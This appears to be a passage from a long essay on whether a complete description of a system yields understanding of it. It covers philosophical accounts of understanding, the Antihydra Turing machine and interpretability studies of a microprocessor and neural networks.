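Linnemann and Michels also point out that scientists know where their models stop working. A physicist who treats a basketball as a point can estimate the angle of a shot, but knows not to use that model for advice about spin. An engineer who tests a small model of a surfaced submarine in a tank knows that its waves will match the real ones only if she scales the speed with the square root of the length. A model a hundredth as long has to move at a tenth of the speed. Neither fact is about what depends on what in the ball or the submarine. They propose attaching this information to the person's model. Outside the range where the model works, grasping it does not give her genuine scientific understanding.

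This second objection applies directly to the vast system. The formula for the average delay underestimates it for Zeus, whose nodes all lie near the surface, so a person who applies the formula without knowing its limits will get the wrong answer. The first objection helps less with the choice of the pole, because scientists have no established model of how such a system makes decisions, and so no one's understanding can be close to one.

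### Saying more with less

Daniel Wilkenfeld once held that understanding a thing is the ability to manipulate a representation of it. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), he proposes that one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can produce more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. She must also have some sense of which information is relevant. On this account, a pupil who knows the rule for squaring numbers understands squares better than one who has only memorised the first hundred, because the rule is shorter than the list and also gives the squares beyond it.

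The proposal accounts for much of what people value in mathematics. A machine with Zeus's 5 × 10²⁸ nodes has about 10⁵⁷ pairs of nodes, each with its own minimum delay, and a person can calculate any of these delays by dividing the distance between the two nodes by the speed of light. She might understand the choice of the pole in the same way if a short rule about heat and forecasts reproduced many of the system's decisions. The complete description would not give her this understanding unless she had a much shorter version that she could expand herself. How short that version could be depends on the system, and mathematicians have ways of measuring this.

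A short formula can compress data very well and still leave the most interesting question, why it works, unanswered. In 1888 Johannes Rydberg published a formula that gives the wavelengths of hydrogen's light from one constant and two whole numbers, but nobody knew why it worked until Bohr's model 25 years later. Wilkenfeld can say that physicists in 1900 understood hydrogen's light to some degree and that Bohr's model let them understand it better. That seems right, but Bohr's model seems to have added more than a better ratio of information to length.

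### Mathematics that does not explain

At every moment there are two exactly opposite points on the Earth's equator with the same air temperature. Nobody needs a thermometer to know this. Take any two opposite points. If they have the same temperature, they are the pair. If not, call the warmer one A and the cooler one B, and move both round the equator at the same speed until they have swapped places. A's temperature minus B's was positive at the start and is negative at the end. Temperature changes smoothly from place to place, so at some point on the way the difference was zero. (A more advanced theorem shows that two opposite points somewhere on the globe share both temperature and air pressure.)

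Târziu thinks that mathematics gives us understanding here without explaining anything. He argues that events in a physical system happen because of facts about that system, so an explanation cannot carry over from mathematics. But the same relation can hold in both. If the equator has the structure of a circle and temperature varies smoothly, someone who understands the relation in the circle also understands it on the Earth. His test is to remove the physics and see whether any mathematics that we understand is left.

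The argument about opposite points also applies to the vast system, whatever it is computing. So does much of what we know about its delays, which depends, apart from the signals, on the fact that no two points in a ball are further apart than its diameter. Târziu's distinction is subtle, though. Many people would say that the argument explains why such a pair of points must exist, and Höhl maintains that scientific understanding and explanation are always inseparable. For the vast system, it hardly matters whether we call the argument an explanation, since a person can learn and use it either way.

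Târziu also says that mathematics may add little to understanding. A map can show a visitor where the sights of Paris are in relation to one another, but not why almost everybody loves the city. Male dung flies mate for 36 minutes on average, and biologists have an equation for how long they should mate to fertilise the most eggs. Solving it produces a longer equation, and Târziu doubts that this makes the flies' behaviour any easier to understand.

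In discussing such cases, he warns that mathematics can find the best strategy only after somebody has decided what "best" means. A foraging animal might save time or save energy, and the best strategies for these aims usually differ. The warning also applies to the choice of the pole. A mathematician might prove that the pole is the best site for getting rid of heat and the equator the best for saving material, and understand both results, but still not know which aim the vast system had.

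### Explanations that do not bring understanding

Siegel argues the opposite, that a person can have a correct explanation and not understand. He accepts the widely held view that one thing explains another if changing the first would predictably change the second. His main example comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job, and that person meets a partner there and has children, who have children of their own. Someone who hears only that Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist would be baffled, even though the claim is true and explains their existence in Siegel's sense, since without the letter they would not exist.

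More information does not necessarily help. She might learn that Lewis wrote the letter because a dissertation impressed him, that the letter was mailed, and that someone on the hiring committee admired his work. These facts are all causally relevant, but she still has no idea how a letter could lead to grandchildren. She needs to learn about the job, the partner and the children in a way that lets her see how each leads to the next. Siegel concludes that a model brings a person understanding of a phenomenon if and only if the model explains the phenomenon and the person represents the model's parts as bearing on the outcome, as a reader does with the events of a story once she knows the ending.

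He applies this to science with the ideal gas law, pV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law correctly implies that heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside. But a person who knows only the law may have no idea how heat raises the pressure. To understand that, she needs to know about the molecules hitting the walls.

One weak point in Siegel's account is "bearing on", a way of representing things that he treats as too basic to define further. To show that psychologists can study it, he cites experiments in which people looked through a picture book about a boy who loses a frog and finds it again. Patients with some kinds of dementia failed to connect the frog at the end with the frog at the beginning. This is good evidence that people have a capacity for linking events to an ending and can lose it, but much weaker evidence that scientific understanding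 consists in using that capacity, particularly for subjects that involve few if any events, such as the geometry of a sphere.

It is easy to tell a story about the vast system's delays, in which a message sets off, the processor at the far end takes 60 million steps, and the message arrives. The complete description of the decision is like the letter with every postal detail added. It contains all the causes, but a reader cannot tell which of them matter to the outcome. On Siegel's account, the description explains the decision, and the reader will understand the decision when she can see how the forecast of a busy year affected where the radiators went.

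### Where the accounts disagree

On all of these accounts, a mathematical description can be enough to understand the delays, and none requires the person to be able to imagine having the system's thoughts. On Hempel's account, a complete description is also enough to understand the choice of the pole. The others differ from his mainly in what the person must do with the description. She may have to pick out the part that made a difference, answer questions about similar cases, foresee consequences without calculating, or follow how one thing led to another. A physicist can do most of this with a formula as short as 2R/c, but nobody can do it with 10⁴⁵ bits they cannot read.

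| Account | Does the general description let a person understand why distant parts are out of step? | Does a complete description let her understand why the system chose the pole? |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes, if she has the derivation from laws | Yes, if she has the derivation, however long |
| Strevens | Yes, if she grasps the explanation | Only after someone removes what made no difference and she grasps the rest |
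| Khalifa | Yes, and better if she has tested rival explanations | Only if she identifies the reason, which she could also learn from an informant |
| Hills | Yes, if she can apply it to similar machines | Only if she can state the reason and say what the system would do in similar cases |
| de Regt and Dieks | Yes, because she can see the main consequences without exact calculation | Only if someone finds a theory of its choices that she can use in the same way |
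| Dellsén | Yes, to the degree that she grasps what the delays depend on | Not as a whole, because no human can grasp it, but a smaller model could give her some understanding |
| Linnemann and Michels | Yes, if she also knows where the formulas stop working | Only through a smaller model that keeps enough detail and whose limits she knows |
| Wilkenfeld | Yes, because a short formula yields every minimum delay | Only if she has a much shorter version and can unpack it |
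| Târziu | Yes, so far as the geometry of a sphere carries over | Mathematics can identify the best site for each aim, but not which aim the system had |
| Siegel | Yes, if she sees how distance bears on the delay | It explains the choice, but she understands only if she sees how the forecast bears on it |

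## Can a complete description leave a system not understood?

A complete description of a vast system might fail to give understanding simply because it is too long to read. We can test this explanation with a much smaller machine. If people can read its complete description in a minute, check every line and still not understand what the machine does, length cannot be the only obstacle.

### Antihydra

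In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. It has an endless tape divided into cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. The state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

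Antihydra is a Turing machine with six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives its full set of rules:

| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | Write 0, move left, go to C | Write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | Write 1, move left, go to D | Write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 0, move left, go to B |
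| E | Write 1, move left, go to F | Write 1, move right, stay in E |
| F | Halt | Write 0, move right, go to A |

Antihydra starts in state A on a tape of 0s. That fact and the table are a complete and very short description of it. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, count 2.32 × 10¹⁷ possible machines of this size, so any one of them can be identified with 58 binary digits, about the space taken up by seven typed letters.

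The people who found Antihydra were working on the busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962. The problem is to find the largest number of steps a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape before it halts. The answer for five states is 47,176,870, but nobody knows the answer for six, and finding it requires determining whether Antihydra ever halts.

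This is hard to see from the table, but in 2024 a researcher who goes by the name Racheline discovered that the machine is doing some simple arithmetic. It starts at 8 and repeatedly adds half the number to itself, rounding the half down:

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, 454, 681, 1021, 1531 ...

Antihydra halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd terms as even terms so far. We can track this with a score that starts at 0, adding 2 for each even term and subtracting 1 for each odd term. The machine halts if the score reaches −1. The first three terms are even and bring the score to 6, and then 27 lowers it to 5. After 1531, the score is 10.

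Both numbers appear on the tape as rows of 1s. After 11 steps there are four 1s, with the head just to their right. The length of this row is always four less than the current term, so it represents 8. After another 47 steps the tape shows two 1s, a 0 and then eight 1s, so the term is now 12 and the score is 2. The wiki proves that the table and the arithmetic agree at every later stage.

People have followed the sequence for 2³⁸ terms, or about 275 billion, and the score is now above 137 billion. To see how unlikely a return to −1 looks from there, suppose that a fair coin decided whether each term was odd or even. Let P(n) be the chance that a score of n ever falls to −1. The next flip takes the score to n + 2 or n − 1, so

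P(n) = ½P(n + 2) + ½P(n − 1)

The solution that equals 1 at −1 and shrinks towards 0 for large scores is P(n) = rⁿ⁺¹, where n is the score and r is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A coin-flipping Antihydra would therefore have a 62 per cent chance of halting at the outset, but only 0.5 per cent once its score reached 10. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) gave the remaining chance as a decimal point followed by at least 200 million zeros. At the score Antihydra has now reached, more than 28 billion zeros follow the decimal point.

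But arithmetic, not a coin toss, determines each term, and nobody has proved that odd and even terms keep appearing about equally often. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, Brubaker uses the mathematician John Conway's word "probviously" for cases like this, where an argument from chance makes the answer seem obvious but a proof is out of reach. Dos Santos and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the answer "remains unknown", and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still listed the machine as unsolved at the start of November.

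Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a similar rule, which halves a number if it is even and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Brubaker corrects a popular claim that Antihydra encodes this conjecture. As far as anyone knows, solving one problem would not solve the other, although a method that worked on one would be well worth trying on the other.

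People understand each step that Antihydra takes and the arithmetic that the steps carry out. bbchallenge, the online project behind much of this research, can state the whole problem in one simple sentence. But nobody can show that the machine runs forever, so if it does, nobody understands why.

### Finding out without running it

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram uses the term computational irreducibility for behaviour that nobody can find out faster than by running the process step by step. Finding out what such a system does at its billionth step takes about a billion steps of work. By contrast, an astronomer can find the Moon's position during an eclipse next century by putting the date into a formula, without following its orbit through the years in between.

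Wolfram thinks irreducibility is common even among systems with very simple rules. One of his main examples, rule 30, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. If the row starts with a single black cell, the sequence of colours that cell takes looks random. But proving that there is no shortcut for computing the sequence is very difficult, since the proof has to cover methods nobody has thought of yet. In 2019 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether such a shortcut exists.

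Antihydra is a useful case because it has shortcuts. One is to do the arithmetic directly. A person can go from 60 to 90 in a few seconds, while the Turing machine takes 2,713 steps. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg found another. Whether each of the next t terms is odd or even depends only on the last t binary digits of the current term, so a program can do most of its work on small numbers and then update the large one with a single multiplication. This saves a lot of computation when the current term is about 48 billion digits long.

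The sequence even seems to have a formula. If we subtract 1 from every term, the nth number after the first is K × 1.5ⁿ, rounded down, where K is a constant of about 7.86. The hundredth term after the first is therefore about 3.2 × 10¹⁸, which we can calculate without working out the earlier terms. But to find whether that term is odd or even, we need K to some twenty digits. The terms divided by 1.5ⁿ approach K, so the obvious way to get more of its digits is to run the sequence. The formula gives the size of every term but doesn't help us find whether the term is odd or even, which is the one property that decides whether the machine halts.

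The same could be true of the vast system. Even if its detailed behaviour is irreducible, it may have many features that people can predict easily, such as how much heat it gives off. An irreducible system may still be comprehensible, but a few successful predictions don't show that somebody has understood it.

Whether Antihydra ever halts is also harder to answer than any question about a particular step. If it does halt, a computer that runs it for long enough will show this. If it doesn't, no amount of running can prove it, because the machine might still halt at a later step. Turing proved that no single method can decide, for every machine, whether it halts, and in 1972 Conway proved a similar result for a class of Collatz-like rules. Neither theorem rules out a proof about Antihydra in particular.

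Chaos also makes systems hard to predict, but for a different reason. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny error in measuring the present state grows until the forecast is useless. Antihydra starts at exactly 8, and a complete description of the vast system would include its exact state, so neither has this problem as long as the system's circuits work correctly. Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, describes a study in which Edward Ott and his collaborators trained a machine-learning program on records of a chaotic system. Without being given the system's equations, the program predicted its behavior about eight times further ahead than earlier methods had. Sanjuán argues that prediction and understanding are very different. Ott's program made its predictions without the equations, and people who know Antihydra's exact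 rule still cannot say whether it will ever halt.

### Steps that nobody has seen

The philosopher Paul Humphreys was interested in what happens to knowledge when computers do most of the work in science. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of the process's epistemically relevant elements. The process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know them all.

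The definition is relative to a person and a time, so a process can be opaque to a student on Monday and clear to her by Friday. It also depends on what the person knows, so even if a disc contained every bit of the vast system, the system would remain opaque to an engineer who could not take in the disc's contents. With 10⁴⁵ bits, it would be essentially opaque to every human being, unless very few of the bits were relevant.

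Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that people who want a computer system to be less opaque may want any of three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure the system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware with particular inputs.

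A person can have any one of these without the others. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a bit in the vast system, causing it to build its radiators in the wrong place. An engineer who knew the algorithm and had read every line of the code still couldn't explain the mistake, because it is in neither of them. She would need a record of the run. But a technician who had the record and found the flipped bit might not know what the algorithm was for.

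Antihydra is transparent in all three ways. Its algorithm is the arithmetic, its code is the table, and anyone with a computer can inspect any step of the run they can reach. Opacity is a real obstacle to understanding large systems, but its absence doesn't guarantee understanding, because someone can see all the steps and still not know where they lead.

### The outcome without the pattern

A person who has a complete description of a system can be unable to derive what it will do, as with Antihydra. She can also derive its behavior correctly but fail to see the pattern in it, as with the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. According to Brubaker, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock first proved that this machine halts by simulating it, with some tricks to speed up the simulation. They knew exactly what the machine did and when, but had no short account of the pattern in its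 behavior.

In 1993, Pascal Michel proved that the machine starts with x = 0 and repeatedly divides x by 3 to find the remainder. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3. If the remainder is 2, it halts. From 0, the values run 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, the first to leave a remainder of 2.

Michel's discovery showed why the run was so long, though it did not change the prediction, which was already perfect. About one number in three leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and this machine happened to produce none of them fourteen times in a row. The discovery also lets anyone answer new questions by hand. If x had started at 1, it would have gone to 9, 21 and 41, and the machine would have halted at 41.

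The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we miss something similar if we describe people only as collections of particles. He distinguishes three "stances", or ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, a person uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. From the design stance, she assumes it will work as its designer intended, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, she treats it as having beliefs and aims, and predicts that it will do whatever is rational given them. Someone who plays chess against a computer normally takes the intentional stance, since she expects it to protect its queen and has no idea what its circuits are doing.

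In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything humans do from the physical stance. On Wall Street they see only particles, but they can work out days in advance which ink marks will appear on the paper that reports the closing prices. When a broker decides to buy 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate.

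Dennett says they have still missed something real if they don't see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. The broker could have used another telephone or chosen other words, or a colleague could have placed the order for him. In each case, somebody would have ordered 500 shares, and no list of particle movements includes that fact.

He then sets a Martian against a human in a prediction contest. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour. She asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same after an enormous calculation that covers every turn of the road, and cannot imagine how the human did it with so little information.

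The Martian does not seem to need the pattern for prediction. She could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another telephone, and a billion other variations, and get every one of them right. But unless she had the idea of an order for shares, the agreement among her billion results would look to her like an extraordinary coincidence. Dennett adds that the Martians could hardly avoid the intentional stance altogether, because they make observations, form theories and talk to one another, and would have to regard themselves as doing so.

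The engineer with a second planet-sized computer can reproduce the choice of the pole, but unlike the Martians, she can't run a billion variations in her head, so she needs the pattern much more than they do.

### Gliders

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett makes the same argument about a world whose complete physics takes one paragraph to state. That world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each either on or off. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three of them are on, the cell will be on at the next moment. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off.

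Anyone who can count to eight can predict this world perfectly by applying its rule, but recognizing certain shapes saves a lot of work. A glider, for example, is a group of five "on" cells that reappears in the same shape one cell further along the diagonal every four moments. To find where a glider will be after 4,000 moments, a person can either apply the rule to every nearby cell 4,000 times or divide 4,000 by four and count 1,000 cells along the diagonal.

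Strictly speaking, nothing in the Game of Life moves, because the cells only switch on and off. Predicting a glider's path as if it were a moving object is a shortcut, and it carries a risk that the full calculation doesn't, since the glider may run into something. People use the shortcut anyway, and with a little practice they can build things out of gliders. They can even build a whole computer, and Dennett imagines one that plays chess. A person watching it could work out its next move cell by cell, study how its parts function, or look at the position on the board and ask what a good player would do. The last method is by far the quickest, but it would sometimes be wrong.

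Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, whether or not anyone has found that description. By this test, gliders and chess moves are real, and not only a convenience for people who can't do the full calculation. Someone may use a simple description with more exceptions or a longer one with fewer. Dennett accepts that two people might therefore attribute different beliefs to the same creature, predict its behavior about equally well, and both be describing something real. If he is right, humans could have two good theories of why the vast system chose the pole, and no further fact to decide between them.

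### Facts with no shorter explanation

This test of what is real also gives an argument for the view that a complete description is enough. If a person tosses a coin a thousand times and writes down the results, there is probably no account of them shorter than the list. Somebody who has the list but no explanation has therefore missed nothing. Perhaps the vast system's behaviour is like this, and people who want a pattern as well as the facts are asking for something that does not exist.

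In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently made the idea precise by measuring the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros need only a very short program, and so do the first million digits of π, although they look random. The results of a million coin tosses almost always need a program about as long as the results themselves. The exact length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for long strings.

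Most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter than the strings, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

The argument that nothing is missing is therefore sound for some facts, but it is hard to use in a particular case because no program can compute the length of every string's shortest description. If one could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. This second program could be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would itself describe the string, which is a contradiction. Chaitin proved the related result that any given set of axioms can establish high complexity for only a limited number of strings, even though almost all long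 strings are highly complex.

People can prove that a pattern exists by finding it, but they can hardly ever prove that there is none. In a computer, apparent disorder is also poor evidence that no pattern exists. A machine that is short of memory will compress whatever it stores, and well-compressed data looks random to anyone who does not know how to unpack it. The vast system's memory might look like coin tosses because the system had already found the patterns and removed them.

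### Short programs that nobody understands

Chaitin draws a conclusion about understanding from this measure, which he sums up in the slogan "comprehension is compression." In *The Limits of Reason* (2006), he treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations. If the program is as long as the list of observations, the theory explains nothing. The shorter the program, the better people understand what they have observed. He finds the idea in Leibniz, who remarked in 1686 that a mathematical curve can be drawn through any set of ink spots on a page, so the spots follow a law in an interesting sense only if the curve is simple.

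Much of science supports his view that comprehension is compression, and so does Michel's rule, which compressed 47 million steps into three lines. Antihydra is the difficult case, because a machine that takes 58 bits to specify generates the entire sequence of odds and evens in its first 275 billion terms. Hardly any data set in science has a theory that short or that accurate. If comprehension were only compression, people would understand Antihydra better than the tides.

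Antihydra is not the only such machine. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system around Google's Gemini model that analyses runs of Turing machines, proposes rules for their behaviour and proves the rules formally. It found exact, Collatz-like rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. Each rule greatly compresses its machine's behaviour, but nobody yet knows whether that machine halts.

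Chaitin could reasonably reply that people understand Antihydra's sequence very well and just don't know one of its consequences. A student can understand the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. But this makes comprehension a rather modest achievement, and it isn't the one people want when they ask about the vast system, because they are interested in its consequences. Wilkenfeld's version of the compression idea does better here because it makes understanding depend on how much useful information a person can get out of her short description.

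In 1988 Bennett proposed a measure, logical depth, that helps explain why a complete description can leave a system not understood. An object's logical depth is roughly how long a computer takes to produce it from a program close to the shortest possible. A list of coin tosses is shallow, because the program just prints the list. A million zeros are shallow too. An object is deep if its description is short but takes an enormous amount of work to unpack. The length of the shortest description doesn't measure this work, which people often can't do.

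The claim can also be tested in the opposite direction, by starting with an enormous proof and shortening it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the proof as roughly 17 million lines of code, more than any human can digest, in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The computer check succeeded the day after the announcement. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the proof.

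Like Marxen and Buntrock with the five-state machine, mathematicians have good reason to believe the result but cannot yet say what makes it true. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that within days Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A determined group could read the shorter version, which removes one obstacle. It will help mathematicians understand the proof if it contains a few ideas that they can recognise and use elsewhere. If Claude mainly found shorter ways to write the same steps, they will not gain much more insight.

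Even a vast system could have a short description. Suppose it began as a one-page program and has since run without faults or outside input. Its complete state today, all 10⁴⁵ bits, then follows from that page and the number of steps it has taken. A person could memorize both, but to find out what the system was thinking about, she would still have to run a planet-sized computer for as long as the original had been running.

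## What have researchers learned from real systems they could describe completely?

Nobody designed Antihydra, which turned up in a search through an enormous number of small machines, so it may not be very surprising that people can read its rules and still not know what it will eventually do. Engineers do design computer chips, and textbooks explain how they work, so we can compare whatever somebody learns from a chip's complete description with the right answer. That makes a chip a good test of what such a description contributes.

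### A chip that runs Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari video game console. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casings of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and worked out from the pictures how 3,510 transistors connect. It inferred another 1,018, which the photographs did not show, from the layout of the circuit. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run the original games.

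Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after an injury to part of its brain, so they injured the chip, one transistor at a time. They forced each of the 3,510 transistors permanently on and checked whether the game still got far enough to draw its first picture. For 1,560 transistors, none of the games did. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one, while 1,565 made no difference. (These figures add up to 3,511, but nothing depends on the extra one.)

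No transistor in the chip is specific to one game, though someone who had only these results might conclude that they had found one specific to Donkey Kong. The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that many kinds of programs use. Suppose one transistor helps an adder carry a 1, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first picture. Forcing that transistor on will then stop Donkey Kong and leave the other two running. With a different set of games, the same transistor might seem specific to another game or to none.

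Each result is still true, for example that Donkey Kong would not have started if a particular transistor had been stuck on. This is awkward for the view that understanding is knowing what depends on what. The experiment gave more than 10,000 correct answers about what depends on what, yet a person who memorised them all would have no idea how the chip draws a picture. Dellsén could reply that these answers concern only one sort of change and that a comprehensive model would cover many others, but it is hard to see how a longer list of such answers would help.

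The other methods did little better. A few transistors were active mainly when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording display is directly related to brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but in the chip these are side effects of the computation. A statistical test for which regions influence one another found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, they recognised the chip's clock in one pattern and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory in another. These two findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip computes anything.

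The researchers were hoping for the kind of explanation that electrical engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and turns on the parts that carry it out, for example by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. The part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels with hardly any reference to particular transistors.

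People can understand the chip, and more data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, who already had all of it. They lacked a method for getting from the data to the idea of an adder. They remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They also admit that their test was narrow. It covered only the opening seconds of three games, and damaging the chip would have been more informative if they could have made it repeat a single operation. An engineer with a complete description of the vast system would have the same difficulty, and if the system had developed its own ways of thinking, she would have no textbook to check her ideas against.

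### The recipe and the result

Most current artificial intelligence relies on neural networks, which are large collections of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network gives good answers. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs, but the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can read every weight and inspect every step of the calculation, but they can't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights.

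Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many networks have no short explanation. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three simple rules will never lose. People have been writing instruction books about Go for a very long time without finding a set of rules that short. A few rules of thumb help a beginner, but however many rules a player knows, the ones she doesn't know still matter a great deal.

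They think much of the world resembles Go. An adult knows that balloons can be rubber or foil, that clowns and children tend to carry them, and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody could work out any of these facts from the others. People recognise perhaps 30,000 kinds of object and know similar facts about each, so a system that matches them has to store a lot of information that can't be compressed. In 2019, researchers could not easily shrink a network for ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no more readable than the originals.

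Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, the best short account of a trained network describes how it came to be: its layout, the goal of its training and the rule that adjusts its weights. These fit into a few equations. Students learn them and then build their own networks, which suggests that they have understood something. The same may hold for brains, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists shift their attention from how the brain works toward how it learns.

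They also reject the comparison to a gas that Nielsen used for quantum computers. Temperature and pressure sum up a gas very well because its molecules are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past. But each brain cell may be unique, and its connections may still reflect something that happened when the animal was young.

Knowing the training recipe clearly gives us some understanding, but not the kind we need for many purposes. Knowing how a chess player trained does not tell us why she just moved her bishop. The recipe also leaves out the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge supply most of the information in the network. An engineer who knew only the vast system's learning rule could not explain why it put its radiators at the pole.

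Lindsay (2022) is more hopeful in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. She accepts that nobody can guarantee a satisfying account of how a given network works, but she thinks it reasonable to expect a description shorter than a list of all its weights and activity. She expects the same of the brain. If a thorough search found no such description, neuroscientists would need to know that too.

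This is a modest claim, since a description could be a thousand times shorter than the weights and still be far too long for anyone to use. The shrunken ImageNet networks are an example. Lindsay also proposes a test for such descriptions. An experimenter can change anything in an artificial network, so she can use the description to predict what a new change will do, and then try it. Lindsay prefers trained networks to the 6502 for testing methods because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Someone who knows that a chip contains adders may find adders in her data and wrongly credit the method.

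### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Within a year, researchers had found a short description of one small network, and the description passed the sort of test Lindsay had in mind. The network does clock arithmetic. On an ordinary clock, five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because we add the numbers and subtract 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained the network to do this for a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). It was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer.

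They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 rounds, it began to get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this kind of late, sudden success "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights what the network was doing. It places each number on several circles at once and adds by rotation. Each circle spaces the numbers differently, according to its frequency k. The number n sits at n × k/113 of a full turn. This network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nobody had programmed in the circles or the frequencies.

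In arithmetic modulo 113, 100 + 50 equals 150 − 113, or 37. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 100 is at 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns plus 140.2 degrees. The number 50 is at 70.1 degrees. Adding the two angles gives 210.3 degrees, which is the position of 37 on this circle.

The network does not handle angles directly. It holds the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry, where x and y are the angles of the two numbers:

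cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 100 and 50 on this circle, the first identity gives (−0.77 × 0.34) − (0.64 × 0.94), or −0.86, which is the cosine of 210.3 degrees.

Each of the 113 possible answers then gets a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and the place the rotations reached. The right answer scores 1, the maximum, but on a single circle other answers can score almost as high. With frequency 14, for example, 45 is right next to the correct answer, 37, and scores 0.998. On some of the other circles 45 is far from 37, so adding up the scores widens the gap between them. If all five circles count equally, the scores for 100 + 50 are as follows.

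| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 53, which ties with 21. (The real network gives some circles more influence than others.)

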